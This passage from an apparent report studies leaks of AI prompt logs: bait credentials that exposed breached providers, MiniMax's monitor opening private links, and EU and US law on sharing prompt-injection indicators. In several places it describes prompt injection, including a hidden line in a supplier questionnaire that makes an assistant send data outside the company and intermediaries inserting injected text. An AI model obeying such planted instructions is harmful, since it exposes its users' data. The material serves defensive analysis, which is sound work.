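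At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests had carried the zero-retention setting. The theft does not show whether the providers had stored those requests despite their promise or the attacker had copied them as they passed through. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore as saying that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside", which fits either case.

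The attacker in the largest breach tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and attempted to add new users to keep access. Dragos considers it almost certain that the intruders also copied real customers' requests. That inference seems safe, since they had no obvious way to tell the test prompts from real ones.

One attacker appears to have broken into two of the providers, because secrets from both were used on the same rented server. But criminals trade stolen credentials, so the server could have belonged to someone who bought them.

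On 1 November this attacker began checking keys with ARTEX, an AI-driven security testing tool. The tool identified itself with two names that Dragos could not find on any public list of attack indicators. Existing sharing channels handle such names well. These names are fixed strings that contain nothing from anyone's prompt, so a company can publish them without compromising its users' privacy.

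### Resellers who switched on logging

Sellers on one marketplace for AI models collected prompts without breaking into anything. They offered the lowest prices and switched on the marketplace's own request logging. The Hacker News describes one seller using a Mac on a home internet connection in France, who took passwords from two prompts, attempted logins by hand and tested several of the planted AWS keys from the same machine.

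Dragos had sent one of those keys only through a different intermediary, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. A customer who read that intermediary's privacy policy carefully might still not have known who would receive the prompt. The intermediary has since told Dragos that it stopped.

Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. An intermediary that can add text to a prompt can also add an injection, and because this happens after the prompt leaves the customer, the customer's own log would not contain it. Even if all forty organisations compared complete logs, they would miss such an attack.

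### What the bait can and cannot prove

If someone uses a key planted in a prompt, this proves that the prompt leaked, but not always where. The request may have passed through an aggregator, a reseller and a host, any of which could have leaked it. Researchers can narrow this down by sending different keys along different routes. If keys sent straight to the host are also used, the host is leaking. If only those sent through the aggregator are used, the leak is probably somewhere before the host.

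If nobody uses a planted key, that proves much less than if somebody does. If an intruder tries 5% of the keys they steal, ten planted keys would expose them 40% of the time, and 100 would do so 99.4% of the time. But planted keys can't expose an intruder who is after business plans and never tries a key. Dragos's findings are therefore a minimum, and they cannot show how many real prompts each reader took.

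Within those limits, the method has an unusual advantage for security monitoring because it needs no user data. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, Dragos advises developers to plant such credentials in their own traffic and treat any use of one as an incident. The forty organisations could do the same to check on each other. If the bank planted a key in a record it shared with one partner, an attempt to log in with it would show that the partner, or somebody with access to the partner's systems, had misused the record.

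### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter, an aggregator, sends its customers' prompts to many of the providers that Dragos was testing. On 22 November it announced that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-retention eligibility from 125 endpoints (each one provider's access point for one model) and notified all potentially affected customers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

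The 125 endpoints include some that OpenRouter withdrew as a precaution, so Dragos did not find a broken promise for every one. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed.

OpenRouter plans to run similar tests continuously, check whether providers forward requests to others, and require validation before it restores an endpoint's eligibility. Previously, the label told customers only what a provider had promised. Regular testing would add some evidence that providers keep their promises, although a dishonest provider might learn to recognise test prompts and handle only those as promised.

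Customers who don't want their prompts stored also have to choose the right setting. The anoni.net digest notes that OpenRouter's training opt-out excludes providers that train on prompts, but not providers that store them.

### A security monitor that opened private links

Dragos reported that the systems of a Chinese AI lab, which it did not at first name, had opened the secret links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to the lab's models. Reuters reported on 26 November that the lab was MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026). Some of the affected prompts had gone to US companies that host MiniMax's models, so those companies' customers were affected too.

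MiniMax had already published an explanation on 24 November. According to the anoni.net digest's summary of that explanation, a security monitoring tool had copied URLs from some forwarded requests, saved them in a security log and automatically visited some of the pages. Some of these requests were marked for zero data retention. The purpose was to look for security threats, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites the Reuters report.

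Federated logging has a similar purpose. The supplier questionnaire contained a hostile web address, and a monitor that collects addresses might have found it. But most addresses in prompts are harmless, and some are secret. For example, a link to a shared document often contains a long random code that lets anyone with the link read the document.

Suppose one of the bank's lawyers pastes such a link to a draft contract and asks for help with an email about it. When the monitor copies the link into a security log, the link remains there after the prompt is gone. When the monitor opens the link, it may retrieve the contract itself and so hold more private text than the user sent to the model.

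The MiniMax case suggests that organisations should compare only web addresses from confirmed attacks, although addresses had looked like one of the safer things to compare. A monitor could check each address against a list of known hostile ones as the request passes through, then discard it without storing or opening anything. It would miss new hostile addresses, which opening the link might reveal. As a compromise, it could store only the name of the website, without the code that gives access to a particular document.

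### Where MiniMax and the researchers disagree

| | MiniMax's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| What opened the links | A security monitoring system | A scraper that fetched links from more than half of the planted prompts |
| Requests with privacy settings | Some had the zero-retention setting | The scraper fetched links from about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection |
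| What somebody kept | Only URLs and IP addresses | At least one full prompt |
| Disclosure to others | No sign that prompts or responses reached third parties, in the requests that MiniMax checked | Somebody on another cloud service tried to copy private code that the prompts mentioned |

송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that test links sent to MiniMax models were opened 40 to 130 hours later. A security scanner could account for most of these visits, but the timing is odd because the model had already answered, so a scan could not have protected that user. It could still have helped MiniMax build a list of dangerous addresses for later requests.

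The claim that a full prompt was stored rests on a single link in that prompt. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent it, someone posted the link in a chat on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, and The Hacker News reports the conclusion that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the prompt.

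The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A log of extracted URLs would also contain the complete link, so an employee investigating Dragos's complaint could have found it there. Other companies can use Feishu, so the post does not show that ByteDance received anything. It does show that somebody could still look up the link more than three weeks after the request.

The attempts to copy private code are harder to explain as a security check. They came after the link-opening stopped on 22 October and targeted only code that Dragos had mentioned in prompts to this lab's models. An outsider with access to the URL log could have made them, since a code repository's location is usually a URL too. According to The News International, MiniMax did not comment on these attempts or on the Feishu post. MiniMax said it found no leak of prompts or responses, but this does not clearly rule out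 a leak of the URL log.

MiniMax has switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and has deleted the recorded URLs. Deletion limits further harm to users. But unless MiniMax kept a sealed copy, an outside investigator will find it harder to check who had read the log and whether it held only URLs and IP addresses.

Atlas Cloud, a US company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three models to treat any password, key or private link in their prompts as exposed. Users can easily replace a password, but a bank lawyer who put a contract in a prompt cannot change what it revealed.

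The case shows the drawbacks this kind of monitoring can have, but readers cannot judge its detection value because the digest does not include the number of harmful links the monitor caught.

### Copies kept for testing

Prompts can also leak from copies made for reasons unrelated to security. In November 2026, Together AI notified customers in *Security event* (2026) of an incident involving prompts from June and July. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) explains that the company had collected samples of requests to three models for software testing and stored them in a private repository. An AI coding agent then published a credential for that repository along with some public code.

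An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, the outsider then tested secrets found in the samples. Dragos has not named the three breached providers, so it is unclear whether Together AI is one of them.

Members of a federated scheme would be tempted to make the same kind of copy. To set a threshold for matching fingerprints, the bank needs to know how often harmless prompts match, and the easiest way to find out is to keep a sample of real prompts. That sample needs a deletion date and access rules as strict as those for the main log.

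### An intrusion that reached confidential requests

NEAR AI sells access to models running in attested hardware. On 8 November 2026 an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the software that ran the models, to take control of one server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

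A program that passes the attestation check may still have a flaw that lets an attacker in. If such a program compared the forty organisations' prompts inside attested hardware, one flaw could expose text from all of them.

The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents that ran outside the confidential environment. Logs also contained two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had reached stored conversations from its Private Chat service.

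In another case that month, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Fireworks AI had disclosed its second security incident. The incident exposed customer data and some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking service. Many of those Notion users had probably never heard of Fireworks.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can also order a provider to keep prompts. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence.

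The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and API customers without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. Customers that relied on OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion therefore had their users' conversations kept for longer because of a dispute that did not involve them.

District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June 2025. The general duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved the following month. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue saving chats from accounts the publishers had flagged.

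In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so they came from logs OpenAI had kept before the preservation order was issued.

OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of these conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million relevant. Removing names and account details only partly protects the other users, as with any redacted prompt.

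Zero data retention protected API customers in this case, but it did nothing against an intruder who copied requests as they arrived. An organisation that stores its own logs can itself receive a court order. If each organisation keeps its logs separately, an order to the bank reaches only the bank's records, whereas an order to a central operator could reach all forty organisations' prompts. If the clinic keeps only fingerprints, it has no text to hand over, though a court could still order it to preserve the fingerprints.

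### How far these cases generalise

The incidents differ in whether deleting prompts sooner would have helped:

| Incident | Where others obtained or could see the text | Would storing nothing have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest breach found by Dragos | Requests on arrival | No |
| Marketplace resellers | The sellers' request logs | Only if every seller had complied |
| MiniMax | URLs in a security log, and the pages behind them | Partly, since a monitor can open a link without storing it |
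| Together AI | Samples kept for testing | Yes |
| NEAR AI | Live requests and old agent logs | Only for the old logs |
| The New York Times v. OpenAI | Conversations kept by the provider | Yes, for the 20 million conversations |

Together, these incidents are good evidence that intruders, intermediaries and courts can reach text that a company stores or inspects for any reason, including security.

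These incidents do not show how often prompt logs leak or are kept against users' wishes. Dragos found three breached providers, but a failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many it tested and how likely the bait was to work at each. Cases also become public only when somebody notices them. Dragos could detect thieves who used what they stole, and none of the three companies had noticed its own breach. Other leaks may have gone unnoticed, while reporters had no incident to cover at providers that kept their promises.

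These cases don't count against monitoring in general, because the three breached providers would have benefited from better monitoring of their own systems. The intrusions came to light only through planted secrets, which are themselves a form of monitoring.

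## What data protection and cybersecurity law allows

Neither EU nor US law contains a general ban on companies sharing prompts from their logs for security. Both set conditions, which are fairly easy to meet for an attacker's hidden instruction and hard to meet for a patient's details. Many of the other barriers come from contracts and company policy, which the parties can change.

### What the GDPR requires of a prompt log

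The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most logged prompts qualify because the log links them to a user's account. Removing the account details does not exempt a prompt if its text mentions somebody else. Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, made this point in a letter about search queries, which resemble prompts. Talus wrote that the GDPR still protects other people whose details appear in a query, even if Google's parent company anonymises the person who typed it.

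Article 5 contains the principles that matter most for logs:

| Principle | What it requires | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for stated purposes and do not reuse it for incompatible ones | Name security monitoring, including any sharing, as a purpose |
| Data minimisation | Process only what the purpose needs | Share the questionnaire's hidden line, not the employee's question |
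| Storage limitation | Keep identifiable data no longer than the purpose needs | Set a deletion date for each kind of record |

If the bank collected prompts only to run its assistant, it can still use them for a compatible purpose. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and safeguards such as encryption. Protecting the assistant is closely linked to running it. Protecting 39 other organisations' assistants is less clearly linked, and training a detector for sale even less so.

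The GDPR does not set a fixed storage period, so the 30-day periods at Anthropic and OpenAI are company choices. An organisation could justify keeping a confirmed prompt injection for a year, since many injections stay online for months, but it would struggle to justify keeping every harmless prompt that long. A court order can override an organisation's deletion schedule, as happened to OpenAI.

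Fines for breaking these principles can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is partly why a cautious lawyer may advise against sharing even when there is a good legal argument for it.

### Security as a legitimate interest

Processing personal data also needs a legal basis. For security monitoring by a private company, this will usually be legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, sets out the three conditions: the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

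The bank should easily meet the first condition. Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest where the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". The recital lists public authorities, emergency response teams, communications providers and security companies, but not banks. However, Article 6(1)(f) is not limited to that list and also covers the interests of third parties, so the bank can rely on the insurer's need for protection as well as its own.

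Necessity is a stricter test, and it depends partly on how well the shared data helps detect attacks. If the hostile web address is enough for the other organisations to find the attack, the bank does not need to send the whole prompt. A fingerprint reveals less than the prompt, but a company can hardly call it necessary if it produces so many false matches that nobody can use the results. Without field data on detection, an organisation will have trouble proving necessity.

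Whether sharing meets the third condition depends on whose text the organisation shares, because an innocent user would not expect their question to reach other companies. About 98% of the flagged prompts in the earlier example were innocent, so automatically sharing the text of every flagged prompt would probably fail this condition. Sharing only the line that an analyst has confirmed as hostile should usually meet it.

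Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for processing data in their official tasks. A public university or hospital among the forty organisations would need a different basis, such as a legal duty to secure its systems.

### Health data and other special categories

Article 9 prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. Neither legitimate interests nor network security is a listed exception. The clinic therefore needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

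The exception for providing health care and managing health systems may cover the clinic's monitoring of its own assistant. It is much harder to use that exception to justify sharing a patient's details so that a haulage company can protect itself. Explicit consent would work in principle but would be hard to obtain, because a nurse may write about dozens of patients a day, none of whom use the assistant.

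Organisations other than clinics can face this problem too. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A bank's prompt log, for example, almost certainly contains a reference to an employee's illness or union membership.

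EU governments have considered a new exception for sensitive data that AI developers collect incidentally. But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a negotiating draft from May, states that the exception should not cover sensitive data collected through prompts while a system is in use.

### Who is responsible when logs feed a shared scheme

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and must follow its documented instructions. The EDPB advises assessing these roles case by case, but the likely answers for common arrangements are as follows:

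| Arrangement | Likely roles |
|---|---|
| The provider answers the bank's prompts and follows its instructions | The bank is the controller and the provider is its processor |
| The provider decides to search the bank's prompts to protect other customers | The provider becomes a controller for that search |
| The bank sends a fingerprint and the insurer searches its own log | Each is the controller of its own part |
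| Forty organisations jointly design and train a shared detector | They are probably joint controllers of the training |

Members of a federated learning scheme could share responsibility for training on prompts they never see, even if each member keeps its own data. In a 2018 case about a Facebook fan page, the Court of Justice held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. Article 26 would require the members to agree who handles which duties, and a person could still exercise their rights against any of them.

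A provider may want to protect its customers by searching their prompts for injections used against other customers. If its contract allows it to use prompts only to answer requests, this search goes beyond its instructions. Article 28(10) then treats the provider as a controller, so it needs its own legal basis, and it may also have broken the contract.

### What the Court decided in EDPS v SRB

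These duties apply to fingerprints only if fingerprints are personal data. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with random codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to the names, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments.

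Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) summarises two of the Court's findings. Because the comments expressed personal opinions, they related to the people who wrote them. The SRB's duty to tell those people who would receive their data depended on the SRB's own position when it collected the comments, not on what Deloitte could do with them.

The Court also held that pseudonymised data (data with the identifying details replaced or stored separately) is not automatically personal data for everyone. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The same file can be personal data for the sender but not for the recipient.

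The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation's definitions of personal data and pseudonymisation are identical to the GDPR's. The ruling therefore applies fairly directly to companies.

### Whether a fingerprint is personal data

A fingerprint is personal data for the organisation that made it as long as the organisation can link it to a user's log record. Deleting the prompt does not break this link if the fingerprint is still stored with an account number and a timestamp.

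Whether data is personal for a recipient depends on the means it has to identify people, including technical tools and other data it holds. EU case law treats identification as unlikely if a law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. This is hard to judge for text fingerprints, because anyone with the right software can check whether a guessed sentence matches one, and there seems to be no published test a company could cite to prove that reconstructing the text is impractical.

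The haulage company knows nothing about the clinic's patients, so it would have no realistic way to identify one from a 768-bit fingerprint. The insurer might have the same patient's claims, including the diagnosis and drug. It could turn those details into likely sentences and compare their fingerprints with the one it received. The fingerprint could then be personal data for the insurer even though it is not for the haulage company. Metadata would increase the risk of identification, especially if it showed that the fingerprint came from the only clinic in the group.

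A scheme should restrict forwarding. If the haulage company forwards the fingerprint to the insurer, for example, the insurer may be able to identify the patient. The Court has held that in such cases the data can be personal for the new recipient and, indirectly, for the organisation that made it available.

Like the Court, the EDPB accepts in its draft anonymisation guidelines that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, according to Chatzitheodorou in *It's all 'relative'*. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, so the final wording could differ.

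A contract that bans members from trying to identify people would help, but lawyers disagree about how much. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EDPB accepted anonymisation backed by contract for Google's search data, although it considered the click data highly unique. Talus warned in the letter that the measures might not be sufficient in other legal or practical circumstances. Forty organisations therefore could not assume that copying Google's arrangement would make their fingerprints anonymous.

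### A clinic's prompt that the detector flagged by mistake

Suppose the clinic is in the EU and checks each request as it arrives. Its detector flags the nurse's message, "ignore the earlier instructions from Dr Weber and halve the dose", and the software automatically shares a fingerprint of the redacted text. The law would apply at each step:

1. **Storing the message.** The clinic now holds personal data about the nurse who wrote it, Dr Weber and, if the record shows whose file was open, the patient. The patient's part is health data. The health care exception plausibly covers a short check by the clinic's own staff.
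2. **Making the fingerprint.** This is also processing of personal data, even if no human reads the message.
3. **Sending it.** The clinic needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for disclosing what is still, from its side, health data. After *EDPS v SRB*, it should also have told patients and staff what kinds of organisation would receive data, even if none of them could identify anyone.
4. **Receiving it.** The haulage company probably has no GDPR duties for the fingerprint itself. The insurer may have them. Both have duties for their own users' prompts when they search their logs for a match.
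5. **Correcting the mistake.** Once the clinic discovers the false flag, it has no reason to keep the fingerprint in circulation. If it erases the data, Article 19 requires it to inform each recipient unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The scheme therefore needs a way to withdraw a fingerprint.

Step 3 is the weakest part of the clinic's case because this message contains no attack, so sharing it protects nobody. A regulator would probably also consider how often the detector makes such mistakes and whether a human check could have prevented them. The clinic's safest option is to receive other organisations' fingerprints and share its own only after an analyst has confirmed an attack and separated it from the patient's details.

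If the software had sent the message in full, the clinic would probably have a personal data breach. The GDPR requires a controller to notify the regulator within 72 hours, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The Council of the EU's May draft would require notification only where the breach is likely to create a high risk.

### What the digital omnibus has changed

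In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation without reasonable means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient had such means. EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept.

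As of early December 2026, the definition has not changed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that EU governments agreed in October to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. Negotiations on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament's talks paused because of a split within its largest political group.

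The proposal would matter less for fingerprints than its critics and supporters might suggest, because under *EDPS v SRB* a recipient can already treat some pseudonymised data as non-personal. It would mainly give companies more certainty about data that someone else might later use to identify a person.

A separate law with a similar name, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did pass in July 2026. It changed when parts of the EU's AI Act take effect.

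### How long the AI Act requires logs to be kept

The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or decide on university admissions. An ordinary help desk assistant would not normally be high-risk. The Act calls the company that puts the AI system on the market the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". The provider need not be the company that runs the underlying language model.

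Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control. Both must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires.

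These articles do not clearly require anyone to keep full prompts. Article 12 specifically requires logging input data only for certain biometric identification systems, where the log must include the input that led to a match. For a text-based system, times, tool calls, document IDs and detector results may be enough. But a log with no record of what the system read might not help anyone identify an injection, so the operator should be able to explain why it left the text out.

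Six months is much longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic and OpenAI normally keep API prompts. A zero-retention contract does not necessarily conflict with the Act, because each company's duty covers only the logs under its control, and the bank could keep the required log itself.

The duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the July 2026 amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). Even then, the duty to keep a log will not give a company the right to share it with other companies.

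### EU rules that encourage sharing

Two EU laws explicitly support voluntary sharing of threat information. Article 29 of NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires member states to let organisations exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities, attack techniques and indicators of compromise. The exchange must serve a security purpose, such as preventing or detecting incidents. Article 45 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has a similar rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies.

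| | NIS2, Article 29 | DORA, Article 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Organisations that NIS2 covers and, where relevant, others | Financial companies in trusted communities |
| Is sharing compulsory? | No | No |
| Main conditions | An arrangement that protects sensitive information | The same, plus respect for the GDPR, business confidentiality and competition rules |
| Notice to authorities | When joining or leaving | When joining or leaving |

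The bank and the insurer could exchange details of the questionnaire under DORA. NIS2 suits the mixed group of forty better because it also lets organisations outside its usual scope take part. The hidden line fits the wording of NIS2 well because it is both an attack technique and something other organisations can search for.

Neither article creates an exception to the GDPR, but Recital 121 of NIS2 supports using legitimate interests for information-sharing arrangements. Its examples of personal data that security work may require are mostly technical items, such as network addresses, web addresses and email addresses, and do not include the text of private messages. The recital also accepts that national law may let authorities and official response teams process sensitive data, but it does not extend this to companies that share information with each other.

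Compulsory reports go to authorities instead. NIS2 requires an organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The loss of one document summary may not count as significant, so the first five victims of the questionnaire might not have to report it under NIS2.

### The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

US law goes further in protecting companies that share threat information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies voluntarily exchange this information with the government and each other, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. The Act allows sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides many privacy statutes as long as the company follows the Act's conditions.

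A company that does so cannot be sued for the sharing, and it keeps any legal privilege over information it gives the government. The government cannot release that information under freedom of information law. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) also lists an antitrust exemption and limits on regulators' use of shared information. These protections address some of the reasons a bank's lawyer might oppose sending a warning. EU law gives no equivalent general protection from lawsuits.

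In return, before sharing, the company has to remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat and that it knows, at the time, identifies a specific person. It can do this by reviewing each item or by using software. This test is weaker than the GDPR's, which also protects people who can be identified indirectly.

The Act has repeatedly come close to disappearing:

| Date | Event |
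|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revives it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs an extension to 30 September 2026, retroactive to the original expiry |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding measure moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026 |

The Act is therefore still in force in early December 2026, but it is close to expiring. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a House spending bill introduced on 8 December includes another extension. Industry groups want an extension until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul's demand for a provision on speech.

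Another lapse of the Act would not make sharing illegal. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explains that the 2025 expiry removed legal protections without prohibiting anything. But a group that plans to share for years can't base its contracts on protections that may expire in a week.

### Whether a malicious prompt is a threat indicator

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", a term Congress defined before prompt injection existed. The definition includes information necessary to describe or identify "a method of defeating a security control" or a way of tricking a legitimate user into unknowingly enabling an attack.

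The questionnaire fits both descriptions reasonably well. An employee opened an ordinary-looking document, and the hidden line made the assistant send information outside the company. Describing the method requires the line and its web address, but not the employee's question. No court seems to have decided how the definition applies to prompts, so this is an interpretation of the text.

Guidance that the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice issued in 2016 treats a phishing email's sender address, malicious link and content as potentially related to the threat, but not the target's name and address. By analogy, the bank could share the hostile text from the questionnaire but should remove the employee's details.

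The Act covers other kinds of misuse less clearly. It excludes conduct that only violates a consumer terms-of-service or licensing agreement. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing something rude may break the provider's rules without threatening any system's security. The same is true of most of the widely copied web injections that ask AI systems for random numbers or stories, and some may count as protected speech.

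A fingerprint of a confirmed injection is probably an indicator too, since it helps others identify the attack, much as a hash of a malicious file does. The nurse's message is not an indicator in any form. If a US clinic shared it by mistake, the Act might not protect the clinic from lawsuits.

### HIPAA and communications privacy

The privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how US health care providers, health insurers and their contractors disclose identifiable health information. It does not generally apply to a bank whose employee mentions an illness in a prompt.

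HIPAA does not restrict properly de-identified data. The clinic can either remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and detailed locations, or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. If it uses the first method, it must also not know of a way to identify the person from what remains. A standard redaction tool might miss a detail such as "the only pharmacist in the village". A fingerprint made from the unredacted message would probably need the expert's assessment.

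Communications privacy law mostly affects companies that handle messages for others. The US Wiretap Act restricts interception of messages in transit, and the Stored Communications Act restricts certain service providers from disclosing stored content. Both contain exceptions for consent and for protecting the provider's own service. A bank that logs conversations with its own assistant can often argue that it is a party to them, but a reseller that copies traffic between two other companies would find that harder to argue. How these laws apply to model providers is unsettled. Some states, including California, also require every party's consent to certain recordings.

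In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications between people. It matters most when an email service's assistant scans private messages for prompt injections, and much less when a user writes directly to a chatbot.

### Does regulation prohibit sharing prompts?

Gill and colleagues present BinaryShield as a solution to regulatory boundaries that stop services from sharing threat information. As a general description of the law, this is too strong. The position depends on what an organisation wants to send:

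| What leaves the organisation | What statutes require | What contracts or policy may add |
|---|---|---|
| Web address from a confirmed attack | Few obstacles if it contains no user's data | Rules on who may approve a warning |
| Hidden line from a confirmed attack | Remove the employee's text first | A confidentiality agreement with the supplier |
| Employee's full prompt | In the EU, show that a less revealing signal would not work; in the US, remove unrelated personal details | Customer contracts, agreements with staff representatives |
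| Patient's details as text | Usually forbidden without consent or full de-identification | Stricter promises to patients |
| Fingerprint of an innocent prompt | In the EU, a legal basis and notice, with further duties for recipients who could identify someone; in the US, outside the 2015 Act's protection | A ban on sharing anything derived from prompts |
| Total count from a large group | Usually few obstacles once nobody can trace it to a person | Secrecy about past attacks |

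Some national laws are stricter than this table suggests. In Germany, for example, it can be a crime for doctors and lawyers to reveal a patient's or client's secrets without authority. Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area also requires a recognised safeguard, such as an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately or standard contractual clauses.

Contracts can block sharing that statutes would allow. The US Act overrides other laws but expressly leaves contracts between companies in place. So a bank that has promised its customers never to share anything derived from their prompts is still bound by that promise, even if the Act would protect the sharing.

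Under the GDPR, what a company may share can also depend on its contracts. A company that runs a consumer chat service and an enterprise assistant is normally the controller for the first and usually a processor for each business customer of the second. If it finds an attack on the consumer service, it can pass the hostile text to its enterprise team, provided that it has a legal basis and removes what the team does not need. Passing a prompt from the enterprise assistant to the consumer team without the customer's permission would break both the contract and the GDPR. The customer can remove that obstacle by agreeing to a clause that allows sharing of confirmed attacks.
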